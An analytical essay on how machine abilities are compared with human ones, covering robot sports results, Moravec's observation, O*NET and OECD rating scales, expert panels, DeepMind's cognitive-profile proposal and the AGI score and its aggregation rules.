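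The 100-metre results come from the humanoid games in August, where Tiangong Ultra, a robot from a Beijing research centre, won the final. Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026) gives the best time of 2025 as just over 12 seconds, but the Indian Express' *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026) gives Tiangong's winning time in 2025 as 21.50 seconds, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Neither outlet says whether the robots steered themselves. In an early heat, Tiangong and Lightning both beat Usain Bolt's record and then ran into the thick mat meant to stop them. Tiangong stumbled into the crowd, and Lightning was carried off on a stretcher.

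Honor lengthened Lightning's legs by 10 cm before the games. No human sprinter can do that, so a robot's time is a poor measure of the ability that a human's time measures. Cars have been faster than people for more than a century, but that doesn't make them better runners. The achievement in Beijing was keeping a two-legged machine balanced at those speeds, which a finishing time measures only indirectly. A more useful measure would be how often a robot falls per kilometre on unfamiliar ground.

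### Why movement has fewer shared tests

A language test is a file that any laboratory can run thousands of times overnight, whereas a movement test needs a robot, a room and someone to put the objects back after every attempt. Laboratories also own different robots, so a difference between two results may come from the software, the hand or the cameras. Clinicians who use the Box and Block Test to measure manual dexterity can assume that everyone who takes it has roughly the same kind of hand. If a robot lifts the blocks with a suction cup, it is unclear whether its score reflects that ability.

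Strength and speed are poor things to test, because engineers can make a machine superhuman at either with a larger motor. O*NET's physical abilities include several kinds of strength, and a forklift would get the top score for some of them. Most manual work is difficult because it varies. A hotel cleaner deals with differently folded sheets, unfamiliar taps and guests' belongings in unpredictable places, and handles nearly all of them without instruction. A standard test has to keep objects and places constant so that results are comparable, which removes most of the difficulty.

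In 2024 Zipeng Fu, Tony Zhao and Chelsea Finn of Stanford University described Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed household robot on wheels that learned each chore from a few dozen demonstrations in which a person guided its arms. Working alone, it then wiped up spilled wine in 95% of trials and cooked a shrimp successfully in 40%. Most adults would rarely fail at either. The tests resembled the demonstrations, so these results show little about how the robot would do in an unfamiliar kitchen. Later robots have probably done better, but success rates on chores chosen by each laboratory don't show where a robot falls on a scale of human ability and are hard to compare between laboratories. This shortage of common tests is one reason the OECD asked experts to rate machine manipulation and robotics.

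### Moravec's observation

In his book *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, which has refined sight and movement in animals over hundreds of millions of years but produced abstract reasoning only recently. The skills that feel effortless to us may therefore be the most complicated ones we have.

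This described the following decades well. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, 18 years before one exceeded Karpathy's score on ImageNet. The children's puzzles of January 2026 also fit, since the models that failed them were already strong at mathematics. But "impossible" was too strong, because machines are now very good at some tasks that people find easy, such as transcribing clear speech and naming the main object in a photograph.

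The sporting results mostly concern skills that are hard for people, so they are weaker evidence against Moravec than they first seem. Hardly any adult could take a game from Hirano or run 100 metres in under ten seconds. A fairer test would use skills that nearly everyone has, such as getting up after a fall or stopping at the end of a race. The record-breaking robots often needed help with these. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* similarly contrasts the records at the humanoid games with the work needed before such robots are reliable in the real world.

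His observation is also less general than people often suppose. Comparing two numbers is easy for both people and machines, and predicting next year's share prices is hard for both. People don't remark on such cases, so the surprising ones are easier to remember.

A rival explanation is that machines improve fastest where they have the most data. People have written down an enormous amount of reasoning but recorded very little of what their fingers do when they button a shirt. If evolutionary age matters most, running should be among the last skills machines master, because animals ran long before anyone reasoned about chess. But if data matters most, machines should master running and table tennis early, because a computer can simulate a falling body or a spinning ball accurately enough to give a robot vast amounts of practice. Ace learned its strokes in simulation, and Sony AI credits part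 of the robot's later improvement to better models of how the ball flies and bounces. The 2026 results fit the data explanation better. By that explanation, cooking and folding laundry have lagged because wet, soft and crumpled things are hard to simulate, and robots should get better at both as they gather experience with real ones.

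## Rating machines on anchored scales when no common test exists

Nobody has given people and machines the same test for much of what people do at work. There is no standard exam in calming an angry customer, and tests of handling objects differ from one laboratory to the next. Researchers who want to rate machines on such abilities have to rely on judgement. They describe what a machine can do, then choose the level that fits best on a scale whose levels have example tasks or short definitions. Psychologists call such a scale an *anchored scale*, and the examples are its anchors.

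### O*NET's seven-point scales

O*NET rates the level of each ability that an occupation requires from 1 to 7. Raters could interpret a bare number in different ways, so each scale has example tasks at three of the seven points. O*NET's *Level Scale Anchors* gives this set for oral comprehension:

| Level | Example task |
|---|---|
| 2 | Understand a television commercial |
| 4 | Understand a coach's oral instructions for a sport |
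| 6 | Understand a lecture on advanced physics |

If a job requires more than following the coach but less than following the lecture, the rater can choose 5. Of the 52 ability scales, 28 have their examples at levels 2, 4 and 6, and the rest vary. For manual dexterity, O*NET places the examples at level 1 (screwing in a light bulb), level 4 (packing oranges in crates as quickly as possible) and level 7 (performing open-heart surgery).

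The examples came from the mid-1990s, and some were outdated by the time O*NET replaced them in October 2024. The level 2 example for oral expression was cancelling a newspaper delivery by phone and is now ordering at a drive-through restaurant. The level 6 example for written comprehension was a manual for repairing missile guidance systems and is now a manual for repairing AI systems.

The anchors are ordered by how difficult they are for people, and that order may not hold for machines. On the visualisation scale, the level 4 example is assembling a metal cabinet from a diagram, and the level 6 example is anticipating future moves in a chess game. A chess program from the 1990s would pass at level 6 but couldn't have read the diagram at level 4. A rater therefore has to check a machine against each anchor separately.

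### Elliott's survey of two magazines

Elliott used the O*NET scales in the study he described in *Issues in Science and Technology* in 2014. He sampled articles published between 2003 and 2012 in *AI Magazine* and *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine*. The articles were technical enough to describe what a system could do but still readable for a non-specialist. He assumed that the systems they described were at the limit of what was feasible, since a system had to work well enough to be worth reporting and be new enough to interest readers. To avoid excessive optimism, he also looked for each system's limitations, such as a narrow range of topics.

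The table shows how many articles fell into each of his four areas, with some counted more than once.

| Area | Articles | Examples of what the systems did |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 15 | Gave a conference talk and took questions; translated car assembly instructions |
| Reasoning | 21 | Made insurance underwriting decisions; solved crosswords at an expert level |
| Vision | 22 | Identified types of fish; located pallets in a factory |
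| Movement | 17 | Grasped lettuces; delivered drinks and laundry in an apartment |

The language systems could often handle a few pages of text, but not a lecture or a book. The reasoning systems did very well in narrow fields. One scored about the same as the average advanced high-school student on a chemistry exam. Common sense was much weaker, although some later systems used the web to deal with a wide range of topics.

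Elliott then compared these tasks with O*NET's anchors. For example, the level 4 anchor for oral expression is giving instructions to a lost motorist, and one of the later systems talked with people about directions and the weather. He judged that systems in all four areas were roughly at level 4 and clearly below the higher levels.

Finally, Elliott looked at what jobs require. He grouped the abilities into two clusters, one for language and reasoning and one for vision and movement, and gave each occupation its highest ability rating within each cluster. About 81% of US jobs needed no more than level 4 in either cluster. He concluded that technology might in principle replace workers in about 80% of jobs, but he expected this to take decades because new techniques spread slowly.

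### How Elliott's rules affect the 81%

Suppose a job requires eight language and reasoning abilities, seven at level 3 and one at level 5. The average is 3.25, but the highest-rating rule gives the cluster a 5, so the job doesn't count towards the 81%. The rule makes sense for judging whether machines could replace workers, because a machine that lacks one essential ability can't do the whole job. If Elliott had used averages, the share of jobs at level 4 or below would have been at least as high, and probably higher.

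The highest of several ratings also tends to be too high, for the same reason that the best score in a group of people tends to overstate that person's ability. Suppose a job really requires level 3.5 on all eight abilities, and the errors in the ratings have a standard deviation of half a level. The highest of the eight ratings will then average about 4.2, which would put many such jobs above the threshold.

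Elliott judged jobs strictly but machines generously. His evidence for machines came from dozens of separate systems, whereas a person who does a level 4 job has all the necessary abilities at once. For example, one system screened medical articles and another collected rubbish, but neither could do the other's task. Suppose a job needs ten abilities at level 4, and engineers have an independent 90% chance of transferring each one from a research system to that job. The probability that all ten transfer is then about 35%.

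Matching machines to anchors by judgement also adds uncertainty. On the current anchors for manual dexterity, a robot that grasps lettuces handles a more awkward shape than an orange, but packing oranges "as quickly as possible" also requires speed. One rater might give the robot level 4 and another level 2. Elliott mentions no second rater, and he called his results "only suggestive". The 81% figure is fairly good evidence about what jobs require, as O*NET rates them. The claim that machines had reached level 4 is much weaker, and the conclusion about replacing workers depends on both.

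### The OECD's five levels

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators are five-level scales made for rating machines. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability.

The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* says a system must "consistently and reliably possess most aspects" of a level to earn it. Under the stricter definition in the OECD's account of its method, a level shows that AI can simulate *all* aspects of the ability up to that point. The ratings follow the looser rule and describe the best systems of November 2024.

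| Indicator | Level | Systems at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o |
| Social interaction | 2 | Language models; social robots such as Sony's robot dog AIBO |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules, for example in planning deliveries |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, Google's game-playing program |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The most advanced language models |
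| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models |
| Vision | 3 | The most advanced vision systems |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms in tightly controlled factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots; industrial automation |

Language models only just reached level 3 for language. They had broad knowledge, worked in many languages and could improve through further training, but they reasoned poorly, made up facts and couldn't learn as they went along. The experts gave them level 3 because they met most of the other requirements. Under the stricter rule, they would have stayed at level 2.

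On the manipulation scale, a level 2 robot can handle objects of various shapes, including moderately soft ones, in a controlled place with little or moderate clutter and no time limit. A level 3 robot would have to cope with changing surroundings and objects that vary in shape, size and weight. The OECD notes that level 2 robots can still affect jobs wherever an employer can standardise the objects and the workplace, as factories do.

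All nine ratings are 2 or 3, mostly because the experts built the scales with what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained at the upper ones. Level 3 for vision and level 2 for manipulation therefore don't show that machine vision is closer to human ability than machine manipulation is.

No single machine has all nine ratings. AlphaZero got a 3 for creativity because it found surprising strategies in board games, but it can't hold a conversation. Language models were typically at level 2 for creativity, and the OECD's *From PISA to AI* puts them at level 1 for problem solving. A reader who treats the nine ratings as a profile of one system will overestimate what any system could do in 2024.

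### Ratings that later systems put in doubt

The OECD planned to update the ratings in early 2026 but does not appear to have done so. In June 2026, its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed a new measure of how exposed occupations are to AI but no new ratings. The published levels therefore exclude OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, two early reasoning models that the OECD left for the next edition, and everything released since.

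The level 2 rating for problem solving is probably the most outdated. In 2024 the experts agreed that language models met some of the requirements for level 3, such as solving problems described in ordinary language, but thought them too brittle to be rated at that level. They said the same about an early version of o1. Since then, models have solved almost all of the research-level problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 and learned to play the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 without instructions. These results make level 2 hard to defend, but they don't settle what the new level should be, because neither test covers the social and ethical side of professional problems.

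The metacognition rating is doubtful for a similar reason. The experts rated language models at level 2 because the models had trouble using unfamiliar information and judging their own knowledge. The ARC-AGI-3 results are relevant to the first weakness but provide little evidence about the second. GPT-5 still scored zero for avoiding made-up facts in 2025, so an evaluator could reasonably raise the rating or leave it unchanged.

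I would be slower to change the ratings for manipulation and robotic intelligence. Sony AI's table tennis robot works under severe time pressure, which goes beyond the description of level 2. But it hits one kind of ball with one racket, and level 3 requires handling varied objects in cluttered places. The running robots of 2026 didn't have to handle any objects.

### The gap between AI and a job

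The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* explains how to compare these levels with the requirements of jobs. Experts on an occupation first judge the level it requires on each scale. Analysts then use AI and statistical methods to extend the judgements from a sample to all of O*NET's roughly 900 occupations and their tasks. The gap between AI and a job is the difference between the level the job requires and the level AI has reached.

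The OECD's example is a teacher who adapts lessons and materials to students' needs and interests. The table shows the OECD's levels for this task next to the 2024 ratings.

| | Level the task requires | AI in November 2024 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Social interaction | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The gaps add up to 7. This sum is only an illustration, since the OECD calls the required levels tentative and gives no total for the task. If AI's level for problem solving rose to 3, the total would fall to 6.

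In May 2026, *The OECD AI exposure measure* applied the idea to whole occupations with an AI Capability Gap index that covers all nine scales. A low value means that AI is already close to what the occupation requires. InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but LPL’s chief economist sees potential* reports values for several groups:

| Occupational group | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support (lowest) | 0.8 |
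| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Community and social service (highest) | 6.4 |

Billing clerks, bookkeeping clerks and data entry keyers have gaps at or near zero. Legal occupations have the second-highest gap of any group, and chief executives, psychiatrists, judges and firefighters are among the individual occupations with the largest gaps. The teacher's total of 7 on three scales is higher than any group's value on all nine, perhaps because adapting lessons is one of the hardest parts of a teacher's job.

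Production and food preparation have smaller gaps than sales, which is surprising given how poorly robots handle varied objects. If the index simply adds up the shortfalls, one explanation is that these jobs demand little on most of the other scales. A job that requires level 4 for manipulation and nothing else that AI lacks would have a gap of only 2, although no machine could do the work. Elliott's highest-rating rule would have counted that job as one that machines can't do.

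Two jobs can also have similar gaps for different reasons. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* gives the example of a data entry keyer, who might lose work to software, and a warehouse operative, who might lose it to robots. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the OECD does not intend the index as a forecast of job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and how employers organise work. The index presumably also uses the 2024 ratings, since the OECD had published no others. If so, it probably overstates the gap for jobs that mainly require reasoning.

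### Faults the OECD acknowledges

The levels on the OECD's scales follow what is difficult for AI rather than for people, so they don't show what share of people a machine outperforms, and a new technique can upset their order. On a well-ordered scale, a system that can do the harder things can also do the easier ones. Language models had already upset the order of the problem-solving scale in 2024, when they met some requirements of level 3 while the OECD placed them at level 1.

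Some of the scales compare AI with the average person, and others compare it with experts. Level 4 might so describe something most adults can do on one scale and something only a specialist can do on another. The gap index adds the two together as if they were equal. The OECD wants future versions to use a consistent human baseline or to vary it deliberately.

The scales are also inconsistent about hallucination, the tendency of language models to make up facts. The knowledge scale doesn't require a solution until level 5. The language scale also puts critical thinking at level 5, but the metacognition scale puts critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3. A developer who solved hallucination would therefore meet a mid-level requirement on one scale and a top-level requirement on another. The OECD attributes this to different views of how hard the problem is, and says it may need to harmonise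 the scales.

The evidence behind the ratings is also uneven. Researchers have decades of benchmarks for language and vision but no formal assessments of social interaction or creativity. Experts estimated the highest levels where they had no solid measurements. The OECD's technical report includes a draft scale for consciousness, which the beta release left out.

### How much raters disagree

Before it built the indicators, the OECD asked experts whether AI could do particular work tasks. It had already used this method with questions from education tests, including PIAAC's. The OECD's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* describes a July 2022 study in which 12 computer scientists rated 13 tasks from German and American vocational exams for six occupations, including nursing, cosmetology and metalwork. For each task, the experts rated their confidence that current AI could do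 it as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, or answered "don't know".

The experts' average confidence ranged from 10% for the task they thought hardest to 92% for the easiest, so they agreed to some extent on which tasks suited machines. The OECD counted ratings of 75% and 100% as a yes, and ratings of 0% and 25% as a no. On nine of the 13 tasks, at least seven of the 12 experts gave the same answer, which was yes for four tasks and no for five.

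The OECD calls this a "full consensus", but seven out of 12 is a low threshold. If 12 people answered yes or no by tossing coins, at least seven would agree 77% of the time. Allowing "maybe" as an answer makes chance majorities rarer. If the experts had each picked one of the five confidence levels at random, they would have reached a majority on about four of the 13 tasks. They reached one on nine, which is clearly better than chance, but up to five experts could still have disagreed or been unsure on each of those tasks.

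Some experts were also much more optimistic than others. Hernández-Orallo's average confidence over the 13 tasks was 30%, and Guillaume Avrin's was 73%. The other ten experts' averages were between 40% and 60%. If those ten were evenly spread, the standard deviation between experts was about 11 percentage points, so the average of a 12-person panel would have a standard error of about 3 points, compared with about 11 for a single rater. The four robotics specialists tended to be more confident than the rest, but the OECD warns that four people are too few to show that their specialism was the reason.

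Part of the disagreement came from how the questions were worded. One task asked for a 3D computer model of a part without saying whether the part was a cup or a car. Some experts imagined a general-purpose system, and others imagined a machine built for the job. Tasks with short descriptions also tended to get higher ratings. For example, the experts gave a briefly described manicure 35% and a fully described chemical hair treatment 19%. The manicure may be easier, but a short description can leave out the difficult parts of a task.

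In September 2022 the OECD tried again with nine of the tasks, adding videos and a more detailed analysis of each. This time the experts used three-level scales from the consulting firm McKinsey to rate AI on separate abilities and to rate what the work required of people. The new scales caused more confusion. Their quartiles didn't correspond to their "human-level" benchmark, so the experts weren't sure what human-level meant. Only a few levels had a concrete example, such as picking up an egg. The experts asked for clear thresholds and real-world examples, which O*NET's anchors are meant to provide.

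A whole panel can also be out of date, which averaging more experts would not have solved. In July 2022, the experts considered it a moderate challenge for AI to write concisely and appropriately for a particular reader. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and in later meetings the experts acknowledged that it had narrowed some of the gaps they had identified.

### Why the OECD still relies on judgement

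The OECD would prefer formal tests that give comparable results for AI and people, but for many abilities no such tests exist. Rating only what researchers can test would leave out much of social interaction and creativity, and would skew the picture of AI towards the abilities that are easiest to measure. The OECD therefore uses the available evidence, including benchmarks, competitions and studies of individual systems, and asks experts for their judgement where evidence is missing.

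Even with test results, someone has to decide whether a robot that moves blocks at random could handle other objects, or whether a model that passes a bar exam can do legal work. The OECD asks experts to judge this after looking at the evidence together. In the 2022 studies, they rated the tasks, saw how the group had answered and then spent three hours discussing the ones they disagreed on. The discussion can expose a misunderstood question, which a simple average would hide.

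I think the OECD is right to use judgement for abilities that nobody can yet test, but its ratings would be easier to trust if it published each expert's rating alongside the final level. A rating of 3 is much better evidence when every expert supports it than when the panel is split. The OECD has announced a monthly survey of experts, modelled on the University of Chicago's panel of economists, which could supply that information. It also plans to identify the levels that most need new tests and to start developing those tests in 2027.

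## Which humans, and how many scores become one verdict

"Human level" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which humans. The OECD's scales use average people for some abilities and experts for others. Other researchers have chosen well-educated adults, champions or the pooled skills of a whole group. A researcher who has tested a machine on ten abilities must also decide whether and how to combine the ten scores, and that decision can change the verdict as much as the choice of people.

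### One machine, five reference groups

Suppose a test has ten questions on each of ten occupations, such as nursing, plumbing and tax law. A machine gets seven right in each, for a total of 70 out of 100.

| Reference group | Human score | Machine's score | Does the machine match it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median adult | 40 out of 100 | 70 | Yes |
| Well-educated adult | 55 out of 100 | 70 | Yes |
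| Best individual among thousands | 75 out of 100 | 70 | No |
| Professional in their own field | 9 out of 10 | 7 | No |
| Everyone's skills combined | 90 out of 100 | 70 | No |

The bottom row adds up the professionals' scores in their own fields, so it isn't any one person's score. A nurse might get nine of the nursing questions right and five in each other field, for a total of 54. The machine scores 16 points higher than her overall, but a hospital would care about the nursing questions, and she does better on those.

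These groups don't fit into a single ranking. If the machine improves to eight right answers in every field, its total of 80 beats the best individual's, but each of the ten professionals still outscores it in their own field.

On ARC-AGI-2, people's pooled skills are enough to solve every task, according to *ARC Prize 2025*, but the average participant solved only 60%. A system that scored 75% would be well above the average participant but well below the group. Testing more people on the same tasks can raise the group's score but never lower it.

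An employer filling one job needs to compare the system with a professional. Someone who claims that a single system could replace a company's entire staff has to show that it matches the staff's combined skills. Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the abilities that well-educated individuals often have, and they exclude combined skills.

### DeepMind's protocol

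Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose comparing AI systems with people in three stages. Evaluators first test a system on a broad set of tasks for each of ten faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning. They then give a large sample of people the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people that the system outperforms on each faculty. The ten percentages make up the system's *cognitive profile*.

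Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education (high school in the United States). They want a broad sample, but they limit it to these adults because they also want to know how systems will perform in real situations, which often require knowledge that people gain through schooling and fully develop only as adults.

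This choice raises the standard somewhat. If a fifth of adults didn't finish upper secondary school, and all of them scored below everyone else, the median of the remaining adults would be at the 60th percentile of all adults. In practice the two groups' scores overlap, so the effect would be smaller. The proposal doesn't specify which country's adults to test, which could matter as much.

Evaluators also need a single score per faculty for each person and system. They could average the task scores or fit an item response model. Burnell and colleagues want them to report the uncertainty as well, since a system may answer the same question differently each time, and a task may not measure the faculty it is meant to.

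### What a profile would show

Burnell and colleagues consider a score below the human median on any of the ten faculties a significant weakness, which will probably make a system struggle in at least some real situations. A system above the median on all ten can, by their standards, match at least half of the sample and will probably do well in many situations.

That "half" applies to each faculty separately. If human scores follow normal curves and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, only one person in 11 would be above the median on all ten. (If the faculties were unrelated, it would be one in 1,024.) A system that passed this test would then have done something about 90% of the sample could not. But if it scored only just above each median, it would outperform only about one person in 11 on all ten.

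Measurement error makes the test even harder to pass. Suppose a system's true level is 0.25 SDs above the median on every faculty, which is the 60th percentile, and each measurement has an independent error with an SD of 0.2. The system has an 89% chance of scoring above the median on any one faculty, but only a 33% chance of doing so on all ten.

Burnell and colleagues say a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty could match almost anyone in the sample across the whole range of cognition. With the same correlations as before, only about one person in 100,000 would reach that level on all ten faculties. The researchers add that no practical sample captures the full range of human ability, so such a result would need further scrutiny.

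Even this profile wouldn't show that a system matches professionals. Suppose doctors make up 0.5% of adults and all know more medicine than anyone else. A system at the 99th percentile for medical knowledge would then rank below every doctor. Comparison with the general population is very demanding for abilities that everyone uses, but much less demanding for abilities that few people train.

Researchers also have not yet established how a weakness in each faculty affects real work. A system that plans badly will presumably struggle with long projects, but Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that this needs evidence. They want developers to test a system on the actual work before using it, and to measure separately how fast it responds and how it tends to behave, such as how readily it takes risks.

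### No real profile yet

The three profiles in the DeepMind paper are hypothetical. To fill gaps in the existing tests, DeepMind held a competition on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, in March and April 2026. It offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five faculties with the largest gaps.

The winners have been public since June. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* names GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, as one of the four grand-prize winners. It also repeats complaints that an AI system wrote another winning entry, but it is an opinion piece based on an online discussion, so it is weak evidence about the contest's quality. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* is an account by one of the winners in the executive functions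 track. All these prizes went to tests, which can contribute to a profile only after a representative sample of people has taken them.

*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entry, in which models schedule employees' shifts. The problems range from 105 to 3,360 slots to fill, and software calculates the best possible schedule, so each answer gets a score from 0 to 100. These were the four leading models:

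| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 | 71.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 | 63.1 |

Claude Opus 4.6 is last of the four on average but second on the large problems, so a company with thousands of shifts to fill would rank the models differently from the leaderboard. The entry gives no human scores, so we can't tell whether 53.8 on a large problem is better or worse than a typical manager would score.

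DeepMind launched another benchmark in November. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, 2026) describes 544 prompts that test how reliably language models answer simple questions. The test addresses variation in a system's answers but doesn't produce a ten-faculty profile. No one appears to have published a profile that compares a real system with the sample Burnell and colleagues proposed.

### The AGI score

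Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their AGI score has ten domains worth 10 percentage points each, and a system that scored 100% would count as AGI. They published results for real systems.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
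| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Some publications give GPT-5's total as 58%, but the scores in the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues add up to 57%.

Much of GPT-5's improvement came from processing images and sound. Hendrycks and colleagues treat GPT-4 as unable to do either, so it received no points for visual and auditory processing and missed most of those for working memory. GPT-5 gained 30 points, 12 of them for tasks involving pictures, sound or a mixture of formats. The other 18 were for reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and knowledge.

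GPT-5's score of 57% is a share of the available points, not a percentile among people. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything tested, which is a stricter standard than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. The test includes calculus, musical judgement and exact recall of text after a delay, so many graduates would lose points. If the median graduate scored 80%, GPT-5 would be 23 points below a typical well-educated person, not 43. Burnell and colleagues complain that existing attempts to measure AGI lack robust comparisons with people, and this score has that fault.

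Scores for 2026 models don't seem to exist. The project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. In November, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues had published a year earlier. Some of those scores must be out of date, given how well later models did on ARC-AGI-3. But even if a model got full marks for reasoning, it would score only 60% overall if it matched GPT-5 on everything else.

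### Who gives the marks, and how much each counts

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions. Anyone can test a system on those tasks and grade it by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This keeps the method from becoming obsolete when a dataset does, and makes it harder for developers to train models on the questions. But two graders can reach different totals, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

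The published scores have no margins of error. If each of the ten domain scores had an independent error of one point, the total would have an error of about 3 points (the square root of 10). The rise from 27% to 57% would still be clear, but a difference between 57% and 60% could easily come from error alone.

Weighting the ten domains equally also gives some abilities odd weights. Planning counts for one point, the same as simple reaction time or moving a mouse pointer, while memory in its various forms counts for 30. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to prioritise breadth and that other weights could be reasonable.

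In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) argues that some abilities matter more than others. He points out that a slow system can still learn and reason if it has time, whereas one that stores nothing can't build on experience. He suggests weighting each ability partly by how strongly it is related to general intelligence in people. His illustrative weights are 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 12% each for working memory and reading/writing, 8% each for vision and hearing, 7% each for memory storage and memory retrieval, and 6% for speed.

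With these weights, GPT-5's score rises from 57% to 64%. Reynolds objects to a scheme that lets a system do well with no memory storage, but his weights reduce the penalty for lacking it from 10 points to 7. The penalty falls because the weights are based on which abilities vary together across people, and almost everyone can store new memories. Reynolds calls the weights a starting point and recommends reporting the equally weighted score as well.

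He also objects to testing a system only once. If a model scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, the first score overstates its lasting ability. Among other checks, he proposes retesting the model under different conditions and correlating the two sets of domain scores. The correlation would show whether the model kept the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses, but it would not detect a uniform decline, since it would still be 1 if every score fell by half.

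### Four ways to combine two scores

Changing the weight given to each ability moves GPT-5's total by a few points, but changing the rule for combining the scores can move it by more than 50. The rules differ in how much a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another. Fourati (2025) calls this compensability in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*.

Suppose one system scores 50% on both reasoning and memory, and another scores 90% on reasoning and 10% on memory.

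| Rule | Scores of 50% and 50% | Scores of 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean: add the scores and divide by their number | 50% | 50% |
| Geometric mean: multiply the scores and take the root | 50% | 30% |
| Harmonic mean: divide the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals | 50% | 18% |
| Minimum: take the lowest score | 50% | 10% |

With the arithmetic mean, ten extra points for reasoning make up for ten points lost on memory. With the geometric mean, doubling one score makes up for halving another, but nothing makes up for a zero. The harmonic mean penalises a low score more heavily than the geometric mean does. The minimum counts only the lowest score, so higher scores elsewhere can't make up for it.

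GPT-5's arithmetic mean is 57%. Its geometric mean is the tenth root of

0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3

which is 0, because long-term memory storage contributes a zero. The harmonic mean and the minimum are also 0. GPT-5 therefore appears to be either more than halfway to AGI or nowhere at all, with the same ten scores.

### Fourati's coherence measure

Fourati avoids choosing a single rule by averaging over many. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores as fractions of 1, the *generalised mean* is

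M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. The coherence measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1:

coherence = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

Fourati started from the version of the scores that gives GPT-5 58% and got these results:

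| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean (p = 0) is 16% rather than 0 because Fourati replaced every zero with a floor of one millionth. He describes the floor as too small to affect the domain scores, but it has a large effect on the mean. The tenth root of a millionth is about 0.25, and the tenth root of the product of the other nine scores in the 57% version is about 0.61. Multiplying them gives 0.15. A floor of 1% would raise the mean to 39% and the coherence measure from about 23% to 36%. A grader couldn't tell an ability of 1% from one of a millionth, so the choice between the two results is arbitrary.

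Fourati also tried a hypothetical model that matches GPT-5 except for a memory storage score of 30%. With the 57% version of the scores, that change raises the arithmetic mean only to 60%, but it raises both the geometric mean and the coherence measure to about 54%. Fourati regards this as a strength, because fixing the worst weakness should raise the score a lot. The same property makes the result very sensitive to the grader. If a grader gave GPT-5 one point out of ten for memory storage instead of none, its geometric mean would jump from 0 to 49%.

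Fourati supports the measure by comparing it with benchmark results. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to the measure's 24% than to 58%. GPT-4 scored 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, which is close to the measure's 7%. These matches are weak evidence, since a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are different quantities. By November 2026 the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 95.8%, but that doesn't show that the model was 96% of the way to general intelligence.

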